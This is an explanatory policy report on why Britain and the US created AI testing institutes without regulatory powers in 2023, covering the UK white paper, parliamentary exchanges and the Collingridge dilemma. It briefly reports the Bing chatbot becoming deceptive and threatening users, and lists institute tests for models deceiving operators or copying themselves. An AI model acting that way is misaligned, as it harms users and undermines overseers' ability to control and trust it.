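# Why governments built AI testing institutes instead of new AI regulators in 2023

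## What was set up in 2023, and how a testing institute differs from a regulator

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence models and advises on what it finds. Britain and the United States announced the first two within a week of each other in the autumn of 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note added to its *Our fourth progress report* (2024), and the US institute (US AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Because the names have changed, this report calls such bodies "testing institutes". They could examine a company's model if the company agreed, but they had no legal power over the company.

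That was a modest response to the danger leaders were describing. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, Rishi Sunak (2023), then Britain's prime minister, warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts who ranked the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, and added that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet, and that some experts thought it would never happen. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," Sunak said, and he announced an institute to test models instead. A week later, at a summit in Bletchley Park, 28 governments signed a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reported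 at the time.

States usually respond to dangers of that size with more than testing. *What is regulation?*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, gives Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and Civil Aviation Authority as examples of regulators that manage risks to public safety. Neither regulator depends on the voluntary cooperation of reactor operators or airlines.

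### From a white paper to two institutes

Britain decided against a new AI regulator before it had any public body for testing AI. The UK government's policy white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 29 March 2023, left AI to existing regulators. Each would apply five broad principles in its own sector, and the principles would have no statutory force at first. A central team would support the regulators, but ministers wrote that its work would "not involve the creation of a new AI regulator".

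Less than four weeks later, on 24 April, the government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is trained on very large amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. At this stage the taskforce was at least as much an industrial project as a safety one. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers talked about "sovereign" national capabilities and productivity growth, and they expected the first pilots in public services within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, also promised that the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability, because she expected the public and businesses to use systems they trusted.

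The taskforce's emphasis shifted toward safety over the summer. When the government chose the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as chair, Sunak spoke in its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, of a duty to "our children and our grandchildren" to see that AI develops safely. On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" meant the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk from them.

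Hogarth's first progress report shows how little expertise the taskforce had to build on. The department that housed it employed about 1,500 civil servants, and when he arrived in June only one was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) counted more than 50 years of such experience across its research team, though years of experience are a crude measure of what a state can do, as Hogarth partly admitted.

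Sunak announced UK AISI on 26 October. On 1 November, at the Bletchley summit, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American institute, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. It would sit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and support an executive order that President Biden had signed earlier that week. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test models for emerging risks. It does not mention any power to give companies orders. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Congress had not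 yet appropriated any funds for the institute and that NIST had only about 20 employees working on emerging technologies and responsible AI.

On 2 November, the last day of the summit, the British taskforce became UK AISI and gained what the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called "a permanent footing". The taskforce's researchers moved to the institute. The department kept two jobs that had been prominent in April, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities.

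The European Union, by contrast, moved to regulate AI. On 8 December 2023, negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act, which included duties for makers of general-purpose models and fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of global turnover, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) then created an AI Office to help enforce the law. The decision took effect on 21 February, before legislators had formally adopted the Act.

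### Four powers that make a regulator

Definitions of regulation vary in breadth. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes it in its *Departmental Overview 2020-21* (2022) as a set of rules and expected behaviours that people and organisations should follow. The Institute for Government divides regulation into setting standards, monitoring performance against them and enforcing compliance, and includes voluntary codes and self-regulating professions. Under a definition that broad, much government advice about AI would count as regulation, and the contrast between the British and EU approaches would be less clear.

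A narrower test asks what a public body can make a company do against its will. For a company that builds AI models, four legal powers matter most:

- **Compelling information.** The body can demand documents, incident reports or access to a model.
- **Setting binding rules.** The body can require, for example, that every developer run certain tests before release.
- **Stopping a release.** The body can order a product off the market, or refuse permission under a licensing system, in which companies need official approval before they build or release certain models.
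- **Punishing.** The body can fine a company or bar it from the trade.

A body that holds any one of these four powers over AI companies is, to that extent, their regulator. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, notes that a regulator may have the power to make rules, to enforce them, or both. It cites as an oddity the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees auditors partly under statutory powers and oversees the accounting and actuarial professions largely through voluntary agreements. The Council still counts as a regulator here because some of its authority is legal. The case also shows that a body can hold some powers without the others. A government could give a testing body only the right to demand access to models, which would be far less than the power to license but much more than Britain gave UK AISI.

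### What UK AISI could do

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding document, which ministers presented to Parliament in November, states that "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." Donelan (2023) repeated the sentence almost word for word in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a 2 November letter to a House of Lords committee. The disclaimer settles little by itself, since a body could carry one and still have regulatory powers, but UK AISI had none of the four powers.

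The institute could not compel anyone to give it information. Its channels for sharing information with companies and others were to run "on a voluntary basis", and the government acknowledged that its programme of evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold) would depend on access to other people's systems. The leading companies had pledged priority access to the taskforce, but ministers wrote only that they would "seek" the same for the institute. Under this kind of voluntary access, a company lets the government in by agreement and can refuse.

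UK AISI could not write binding rules either, though it would supply evidence and technical tools to the people who did. It planned to test models before they reached the public, but it could not stop a release. It would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions" and would not designate any system as "safe". The document's glossary adds that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for deployment.

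The refusal to call any model safe had a reasonable scientific basis. The UK government conceded that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to establish that its safeguards work, so a safety certificate would have overstated what the tests could show. But a regulator can block a product that fails a test without vouching for every product that passes, so the weakness of the science does not by itself explain why there was no power to block models.

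The document provides for no penalties. If the institute found something alarming, the government hoped that companies would act on its findings, through processes that officials were still working out.

This is hard to square with the language of the launch. Sunak's stated goal was to work with partners "to ensure AI systems are safe before they are released", and the UK government promised on 2 November to make sure that AI developers "are not marking their own homework". Under the founding document, the institute would test a developer's systems with the developer's consent, and the developer would decide how to respond to the results.

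UK AISI did get a broad mandate, with three core functions.

The first was to develop and run evaluations of advanced AI systems, initially in four areas. Evaluators would examine whether the systems could help malicious actors, for instance with cybercrime, biology or chemistry, and whether they could harm society, for instance through biased outputs, manipulation or effects on democracy. They would also test whether the systems' safeguards held up under attack, and look for abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or self-copying without help.

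The institute's second function was research. The government acknowledged that testing would not be enough, because evaluations might have fundamental limits and governing AI well takes more than assessing risk. The institute would therefore work on better evaluation methods, tools for governance and neglected approaches to making systems safer. One of its research problems was that evaluators can underestimate a system, which matters a good deal if governments rely on the results.

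The third was to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what firms can tell each other, and the government thought the institute might serve as a trusted intermediary.

The institute had no legal powers, but it was well resourced. Ministers promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as it was still needed, and to give the institute priority access to public supercomputers.

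### Hard cases

The four-power test gives a quick answer for UK AISI. Some other arrangements strain it more.

A standards body's voluntary guidance can become the industry norm. NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and Japan later aligned its AI guidelines for business with it, according to Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024). Guidance with that kind of reach changes what companies do, and it could well count as regulation on the Institute for Government's broad definition. But a company that ignores it breaks no law, and NIST cannot make it comply. Araujo, Fort and Guest's paper, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, distinguishes developing standards, which means identifying good practice and writing it down, from setting them, which means turning guidelines into rules that are often enforceable. Guidance needs a law behind it to have legal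 force. The EU's codes of practice for general-purpose models, for example, have weight because of the AI Act. A company need not follow a code, but if it doesn't, it has to prove by more burdensome means that it complies with the Act.

A testing body is harder to classify when a minister can act on its findings. In Britain ministers sometimes regulate directly. The Institute for Government gives the example of the transport secretary, who can approve and amend technical requirements for the design of road vehicles. If the technology secretary had held a similar power over frontier models, UK AISI could have had the same staff, tests and disclaimer, but its reports could have ended in a ban. Companies would then have been right to treat it as the technical arm of a regulator. UK AISI did not have that role in November 2023, because the government had decided in March not to legislate at first.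 It could give its results to existing regulators, which could use them within the powers they already had in their own sectors.

The EU AI Office is a regulator that also runs tests. The European Commission told it to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, a task very similar to one in the British document, and to investigate possible breaches of the rules. Formally, the Office helps prepare decisions that the Commission takes. But it is part of the Commission, just as UK AISI is part of a British ministry, so each should be judged together with the authority it reports to. The Commission had legal powers over model developers coming into force, while the British ministry had no equivalent.

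Testing institutes and regulators may both run tests, but they differ in what the law allows someone to do with a bad result.

### The first wave of institutes

Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese bodies as a "first wave" with a common design. All three were technical government bodies with specialists at their core, and none had regulatory powers. They concentrated on the safety of advanced AI and left the rest of AI policy to other departments. All three did research, worked on standards and cooperated with other governments and industry, and they used evaluations in all of this work.

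The institutes differed a good deal. By October 2024 UK AISI had dozens of researchers and had published substantial results from its tests. US AISI had about a dozen staff, $10 million and detailed plans, but had not published any account of its evaluations. The Japanese institute had announced that it would not conduct any research and development; it expected to draw on evaluations from abroad. US AISI was also closer to standard-setting than UK AISI, which left that work to a separate AI Standards Hub. The institutes formed a group partly because they had all grown out of the process that led up to Bletchley.

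Araujo and colleagues think the lack of regulatory power helped these institutes. It spared them the procedures that come with coercive authority, let them stay small and move quickly, kept them out of some political fights, and made cooperation with companies easier. They also see a case for giving one agency both the experts and the legal powers, since it might write technically sounder rules. And they suspect that being part of a government helped the institutes negotiate access, because a company that refused might face stronger measures later. If they are right, voluntary access in 2023 depended partly on the possibility of future regulation.

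These are judgements about how the design worked, made about a year after the first announcements. They are weak evidence of why governments chose it, and why the institutes emerged is outside the paper's scope.

### Two separate questions

Official documents from 2023 tend to explain why governments built the capacity to test AI, but not why they did not also create a regulator, which is a harder question.

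In her letter to the Lords committee, Donelan gave three reasons for government testing. Companies did their own safety research, but to no common standard of quality or consistency. Only governments could run tests that touched on national security, because these required very sensitive knowledge and could have legal consequences for private firms. And governments needed to understand the technology better to make effective policy. The first two are good reasons to hire experts and test models, but not to withhold legal powers from the people doing the testing. If anything, a regulator needs independent tests more than an adviser does. The third reason could bear on both testing and legal powers, but it justifies delaying regulation only if rules written in 2023 would have done more harm than having none while the government learned.

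The European Commission set up the AI Office within three months of the Bletchley summit to both test and regulate AI, so governments did not have to choose between the two.

The order of events in Britain also supports this. Ministers ruled out a new AI regulator on 29 March 2023, before the taskforce had its £100 million, a chair or a research team, and seven months before Sunak announced UK AISI. The decision covered AI across the whole economy, and the government left itself room to revise it. But the taskforce's findings about frontier models cannot have prompted the decision, because the taskforce had not yet tested any models.

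## Britain's white paper and the case against a new regulator

Britain's policy of leaving AI to existing regulators predated ChatGPT and was about five years old when ministers restated it in March 2023. In its 2018 reply to a House of Lords committee, the government agreed that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate at that stage and that sector regulators were best placed to judge what their fields needed (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, 2023).

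The white paper gave that policy a fuller defence. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The danger of an AI system depends on what people use it for.
2. Existing regulators already understand those uses in their own sectors.
3. New legal duties would be rigid, and the technology would soon outgrow them.
4. Existing regulators should therefore apply a common set of principles, at first without the force of law, with help from a team in central government. Britain does not need a new AI regulator.

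### How well the steps hold up

The UK government chose to judge AI's risk by how it is used, rather than assign a risk level to any technology or whole sector. Ministers wrote that AI that looks for superficial scratches on machinery can be fairly low-risk even in critical infrastructure, and that a chatbot for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. This approach also lets a regulator consider what would be lost by not using AI, for instance in a hospital.

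For most of the AI that people encountered in 2023, relying on existing regulators looks sensible. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had published a roadmap in 2022 for AI and software in medical devices. A new regulator would have had to learn what the MHRA already knew and build similar expertise in banking, transport and employment. Ministers thought a cross-sector AI regulator would cause "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the existing expert regulators.

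The case that laws would be too rigid is more mixed. Ministers feared that new requirements on businesses would hold back innovation and slow the government's own response to later advances. They avoided a strict legal definition of AI for the same reason. They had some evidence from Brussels. Roberts and colleagues pointed out that legislators there were already having to revise the draft AI Act because of large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. This is an argument against writing technical detail into a statute, but Parliament can also pass a short law that gives a regulator broad powers and lets it update the detail. Such a regulator might adapt faster than several regulators who each interpret the same principles separately.

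Doing nothing could also stifle innovation. Businesses had told the UK government that the existing patchwork of rules created uncertainty. As a compromise, the government chose common principles without legal force.

### Five principles and a postponed duty

Ministers asked regulators to apply five principles:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and withstand attack, and the people responsible for them should keep checking for risks.
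- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn how and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them. The white paper created no new legal route for doing so.

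Regulators could decide for themselves how to apply these principles. Ministers expected to strengthen the arrangement later, "when parliamentary time allows", with a legal duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. The duty would require a regulator to take account of each principle and be able to show that it did, but would not require it to act. A regulator could consider fairness, conclude that its sector needed no new measures, and still meet the duty.

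Even the postponed law would have bound regulators, not companies, and would have given regulators no new powers over AI developers. Ministers also kept the option of dropping it if the principles worked well enough without it, though some regulators had already told ministers that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles.

Ministers had proposed only a small coordinating layer in 2022, and many respondents argued for something stronger. The government promised central functions to monitor how the framework performed, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, watch for new risks, advise businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with those abroad. It would also support a "sandbox", a scheme in which regulators help companies bring new products to market. The government would run these functions at first and might hand them to an independent body later.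 The central team could support regulators but had no authority over AI companies.

Roberts and colleagues saw strengths in the design. Regulators could respond to a new use of AI without waiting for a statute, as the College of Policing had done with its national guidance on live facial recognition for police forces in England and Wales. They added that guidance protects people only as well as the law beneath it. They also described a constitutional obstacle to a single AI law, an obstacle ministers had discussed only briefly. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control some of the areas where AI matters, including health and education. A law for the whole UK would have to rest on powers that Westminster had kept, such as data protection, or get the consent of the devolved governments. Westminster could override them only by breaking a constitutional convention.

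### The gap for foundation models

The argument is harder to sustain for foundation models. The UK government conceded that researchers did not agree on how these models worked, what they could do or what risks they posed. A small number of organisations built the models and many more businesses built products on them, so a defect in one model could quickly affect every product that relied on it. Ministers wrote that large language models were therefore "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator".

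That is a large concession because the white paper's whole plan relied on existing regulators. They could deal with a bank's chatbot or a hospital's, but no particular regulator was responsible for the model underlying both.

Even so, ministers judged it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models. They thought such action could stifle innovation, discourage adoption and distort Britain's AI industry. The central team would monitor the models closely, and regulators might choose to issue guidance or requirements for their developers. Ministers also hoped to rely on technical standards and "assurance", meaning audits, impact assessments and other checks on whether a system can be trusted.

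Ministers were just as cautious about who should answer for a model's faults. Their general rule was that legal responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to identify, assess and reduce a risk. For a model's dangerous abilities, that will often be the developer, who trains the model and can test it before anyone else. But ministers also warned that making developers too responsible for what other companies did with their models would hamper innovation, and said it was too soon to decide. The warning is fair when a lender uses a general model to make biased loan decisions that the developer could not have foreseen, but less so when the developer could have found the problem in its own tests.

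Ministers did raise one idea that could have led to new legal requirements. In a case study on large language models, they suggested monitoring the computing power that companies use to train them, which is easier to measure than data or talent. They wrote that this "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". But they noted that computing power would become a less reliable guide to who had access to powerful models if open-source development spread.

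A reporting rule of this kind would have applied to a model because of its size, before anyone had used it. That would have contradicted the white paper's section headed "Regulating the use – not the technology". The rule would also have given the state a legal right to information from frontier developers, which is one of the four powers that separate a regulator from a testing institute. In March the government did no more than ask for the public's views on measuring computing power.

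### A medical chatbot and a cyberattack

Two cases show where the first step of the argument works and where it gives out.

Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a general model and sells it as a medical device that tells patients what might be wrong with them. The MHRA is the obvious regulator. It can ask how often the chatbot is wrong, for which patients, and whether a doctor checks the advice. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can ask what happens to the patients' records. Neither regulator needs to worry much if someone else uses the same model to summarise long articles because, as ministers said, the danger comes from how the model is used. The law was incomplete even for the medical chatbot. The UK government listed unclear liability for bad advice from automated triage as a problem.

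Suppose a developer has trained, but not deployed, a general model that can find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. The model has no customers and belongs to no sector, so the MHRA and the financial regulator have no product to examine. The Information Commissioner's Office could look into any personal data in the training material, but it would learn little about whether the model can help a hacker. The police can pursue an attacker after an attack, but if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot take the copies back.

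The risk was plausible in March 2023. The white paper's list of AI risks includes hackers with little technical skill using language models to produce phishing campaigns that can deliver malicious software.

A defender of the white paper could correctly reply that a model's abilities harm nobody until somebody uses them, and that the same skills help security teams find and repair weaknesses. But no regulator supervises the attacker. Before release, the developer is the one identifiable party who can test the model, restrict access to it or hold it back, so a government that wants to prevent the attack has to deal with the developer. Harm may still depend on use, but the government can no longer use that premise to identify which regulator should act, as the white paper's argument required.

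Even so, Britain may not have needed a new regulator. Parliament could have given an existing one powers over developers, and the UK government said it might change regulators' remits where an important risk fell between them. It had accepted that self-driving vehicles could require similar changes. Ministers wrote that British road safety relied on licensing human drivers, and that regulators could not solve this problem by themselves once software did the driving.

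Ministers relied on the central risk team to identify and rank the most serious risks, including biological threats and existential risks from highly capable AI, and to propose measures against them. They also said that a pro-innovation approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk". In the cyberattack case, the team might have learned about the model and warned ministers, but it could not have required the developer to hand the model over for testing.

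### How two decisions became linked

Ministers turned down a new regulator in March because of how they thought AI should be governed across the economy. Those reasons do not necessarily apply to the institute, which they announced in October because they were worried about a few very capable models.

By the summer, Sunak was presenting testing as a way to begin overseeing AI without a new law. He told MPs on 4 July that much could probably happen without legislation, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). At least in the initial stages, he said, the government might just need to "get in there and do safety evaluation on the models".

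The government's tone changed as well. On 28 November, the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee pressed Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, on the government's move towards "safety first". Camrose acknowledged the shift in emphasis (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said the white paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, but maintained that its content had not.

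The new institute was also outside the structure ministers had designed in March. Camrose confirmed to the Communications and Digital Select Committee that UK AISI and the central risk team were separate. He put the total commitment to the institute at £400 million, but one of his officials could not give the risk team's budget. Another official said the institute's tests would feed into the team's work, since until then only industry had been able to assess what frontier models could do.

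Yet the case against a new regulator hardly changed. Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December that a standalone regulator would duplicate a lot of work, because AI is in every sector, and would take a long time to set up (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

The risk of duplicating existing regulators' work is a good argument against a regulator for all AI, but a poor one against a regulator for the handful of companies that train frontier models, because ministers had already said that those models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. A frontier regulator would have overlapped with existing ones in areas such as data protection, but far less than a general AI regulator would have in medicine or finance.

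The argument about delay was stronger. Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that passing a law in Britain takes about a year on average, and that the next set of models would arrive within six months. UK AISI could start testing them straight away. That is a good reason to begin with voluntary tests, but it does not explain why the government could not prepare a bill at the same time.

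### Objections and rival proposals

The best-developed academic criticism came from Roberts and colleagues, who published their assessment in *Internet Policy Review* on 26 May, eight weeks after the white paper. They thought regulation by sector could work but doubted that this government would give regulators the staff and powers to do it. A study the government had commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, had found "significant readiness gaps" among regulators. Public bodies would struggle to compete with industry salaries.

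Roberts and colleagues also saw a pattern of weakening oversight. A data protection bill would have required government approval for the Information Commissioner's codes of practice and given the office a duty to promote growth and innovation. The government had once promised its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation legal independence, but that promise had disappeared from official documents. The centre now worked in voluntary partnership with government bodies, which could ignore inconvenient advice, and Roberts and colleagues thought this discouraged the centre from offering it.

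Their third case was the Digital Markets Unit, which Britain set up in 2021 to deal with the market power of the largest technology companies. Two years later it still lacked the legal powers ministers had planned for it, although the government had recently said it would legislate. Like UK AISI after it, the unit began with expert staff and a mission but no authority over the companies it studied. Ministers had intended the unit to get such authority, however, and made no similar promise for UK AISI.

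Roberts and colleagues worried most about general-purpose AI. If each regulator interpreted the five principles differently, companies might look for the easiest way to satisfy them, and even a well-funded central team would struggle to coordinate so many bodies. They concluded that a sector-based approach was unlikely to be enough for such systems. This was a forecast, since the framework had barely started, but much of the evidence for it came from ministers' own case study.

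The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was kinder to the white paper. In its interim report of 31 August, it called the sectoral approach "a sensible starting point", because new regulators take time to establish. It wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next session of Parliament that would at least create the postponed duty on regulators, but it did not ask for a new regulator. It worried mainly that if the government missed that session, the election that followed would make a new law unlikely before late 2025, and that the EU's rules might by then have become the standard everyone followed.

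The King's Speech of 7 November, which lists the laws the government plans for the session, did not include the AI bill the committee wanted. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, called the omission disappointing in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023). The government's formal reply came on 16 November. According to *Governance of AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the government did not want to rush to legislate and preferred to learn about AI's capabilities and risks first.

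In December, Clark asked Donelan how a one-clause bill would stifle innovation if all it did was make regulators have due regard to the government's own principles. Donelan answered that regulators already had to obey the law, and that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that one aspect of AI and leave out the rest. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that every country would have to legislate eventually and that rushing would help nobody. She did not say how the clause would hurt a business. Clark had the stronger argument here, since the duty fell on regulators and the government had proposed it.

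But the clause would have done little about the cyberattack case, because a duty to consider the principles doesn't help with a model that no regulator oversees. The committee's other request, for a gap analysis of whether regulators had the resources and powers they needed, might have helped more. Donelan said that her department was reviewing this continuously, though less formally than the committee wanted, and that it had given £2 million to a forum through which four of the main digital regulators cooperate. Sarah Munby, the department's top civil servant, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that regulators typically already had the legal basis they needed and that the open questions were mostly about guidance. That may well have been true of the regulators she was talking about, but asking regulators about their own sectors is not a reliable way to find a risk that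 falls outside all of them.

On 22 November, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a rival design in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023). It was a private member's bill, which a backbencher introduces independently of the government and which rarely becomes law. The bill would have created an AI Authority, which Holmes (2023) insisted should not be an "outsized, do-it-all, regulator". The Authority would mainly make sure that existing regulators met their obligations on AI, and it would also review current laws and look for gaps. The bill also set out the white paper's five principles as what AI regulation should deliver, according to SCL's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has first reading in the House of Lords* (2023).

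The bill would have imposed stricter duties on companies than anything ministers had proposed. Any business that developed, deployed or used AI would have had to be open about it, test it thoroughly and appoint an AI officer. Anyone involved in training AI would have had to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they had used. This last duty was meant to protect writers, artists and other owners of creative work, but it would also have let the Authority compel information from frontier developers, making it a weak regulator in the sense used here. Holmes described no power to inspect a model for dangerous abilities or to stop its release.

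His bill shows that ministers had more options than one giant AI regulator or none. A small authority could have coordinated the existing regulators and held a few legal powers over developers. It could easily have taken on the statutory reporting that ministers had suggested in March.

The government rejected the bill. In the Lords debate on 22 March 2024, Camrose defended a combination of principles, international leadership and "voluntary measures on developers", as Holmes later quoted him. Camrose said this approach was right for today because it let the government keep up with "rapid and uncertain advances in AI". A year earlier, the leading argument had been that AI's risks depend on how it is used. Six weeks before the debate, the government's response to the white paper consultation had set out early thinking on binding requirements for a few developers of the most powerful systems,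 Computer Weekly reported.

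## The claim that governments must understand frontier AI before regulating it

In a speech on 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak gave two reasons for not rushing to regulate AI. The first, which he called "a point of principle", was that Britain believed in innovation, so his government would "always have a presumption to encourage it, not stifle it". Second, he asked how, "in any case", anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

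A government may hesitate to write rules for frontier AI because it doesn't understand the technology or because it presumes in favour of innovation, and it can have either reason without the other. UK AISI's tests might one day provide the missing understanding, but they could not remove a presumption in favour of innovation.

Sunak gave the same two reasons when answering questions that day, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. He planned to "first build the understanding" and move to something more practical later, "when we know exactly what we're dealing with". People who disagreed about how far to favour innovation could all accept that order, so the argument that governments didn't yet understand AI had wider appeal than the argument for innovation.

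### The case for learning first

The argument is that governments should test first and regulate later, because good rules depend on knowledge of the risks. On this view, governments lacked that knowledge in 2023, companies held much of what existed, and a public testing body could acquire it.

The need for knowledge is easy to defend. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article Edward Parson wrote before ChatGPT, argues that to control a risk, a government must know what the risk is, which activities affect it and through what mechanism. Without that knowledge, officials cannot tell which intervention would help or what new risks it might create. A rule aimed at the wrong mechanism burdens companies and leaves the danger in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of the scientific review that Britain commissioned at Bletchley, similarly warns that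 policies based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or even harmful.

Ministers openly admitted how little they knew. In her foreword to the institute's founding document, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment", and the UK government defined the institute's mission as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI.

AI companies did know more about their models than governments did. The UK government noted that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most of this work happened inside the top AI companies, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. If a developer reported that its model gave no useful help with a nerve agent, officials could not check the claim themselves.

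Companies could also keep quiet about failures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023. Users found that it sometimes became deceptive or aggressive, and even threatened them. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

A government team with its own experts could close part of this gap. It could run the same tests on several companies' models and compare the results, which no developer could do with its rivals' models. There was also some reason to expect cooperation, since eight leading developers agreed at Bletchley to give several governments early access to their models, according to the Center for AI Safety.

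An outside tester with access to a finished model learns mainly what the model does. The tester depends on the company to disclose how it trained the model, what its own staff found and what went wrong along the way. Governments also wanted to know some things that nobody knew. Sunak said that even the developers "don't always fully understand what their models could become capable of".

He was conflating two kinds of ignorance that need different remedies. A legal right to see documents can overcome secrecy, but only research can reduce scientific uncertainty, and it may not succeed. Both problems are strong reasons to create a testing institute, but delaying legislation in the meantime is justified only on the further assumption that a law would do nothing to help the government learn.

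### The Collingridge dilemma

Scholars of technology call the problem Sunak described the dilemma of control. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a society can steer a technology most easily in its early stages, when it knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is apparent, he wrote, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

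Cars are a familiar example. As Parson puts it, governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began cleaning them up. By then, an industry and its customers had a stake in keeping things as they were.

Both sides of the AI debate can use the dilemma, citing either the missing knowledge as a reason to wait or the loss of control as a reason to act early. In 2023 hospitals, banks and software firms were only starting to build on frontier models. With each year of waiting, the government would learn more about the models, but more businesses would depend on them.

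The Center for AI Safety presented the new institutes as a "straightforward" answer to the dilemma, because they would gather information quickly, before the technology spread. But this answers only half of the dilemma, because testing institutes help governments learn faster but do nothing to keep the technology easy to change in the meantime.

Collingridge advised societies to prefer decisions they can correct, by keeping several options open, moving in small steps, and choosing technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. Applied to Britain in 2023, his advice is a reason to avoid a rigid statute, but not a reporting duty, which Parliament can repeal in a year or two. It is also a reason not to let companies take steps that nobody can reverse, such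 as publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download.

Delay may also do more harm than early action. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, published in 2025, makes this argument about AI systems connected to critical infrastructure, where a failure can spread to other systems and multiply the damage. The burden of an early precaution, such as adding safeguards after worrying interim test results, tends to be fixed. The argument is theoretical and applies only where systems are tightly linked, which frontier models mostly were not in 2023. But it does show that a government can't assume that waiting is the cautious choice.

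Ignorance about a technology's risks has even led people to pause the technology rather than delay regulating it. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that new experiments with recombinant DNA, which combine genes from different organisms, might release something catastrophic. According to Parson, researchers observed a moratorium while experts assessed the danger, then resumed work under tighter laboratory rules. He admits that no one can be sure whether this was good risk management or luck. The moratorium also depended on conditions that were missing in AI. The scientists were a small community and many relied on public grants, so they could agree to pause far more easily than companies racing to sell products.

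Parson thinks the dilemma is real but that societies escape it more often than Collingridge's stark wording implies. They have managed nuclear power and aviation fairly well with incomplete knowledge, because the danger is concentrated in a limited number of facilities run by competent organisations, and nearly everyone accepts the need for strict control. He considers AI one of the hard cases because the term loosely covers many different activities, so a rule may cover too much or too little, and developers can get around it.

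The uses of frontier AI in 2023 were as open-ended as Parson feared, but its developers were few and easy to find because the most capable models cost more than $100 million each to train, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing such models. A government would have struggled to decide where to start if it wanted to control all AI, but it could have begun watching the frontier by writing to a handful of companies.

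### What researchers already knew

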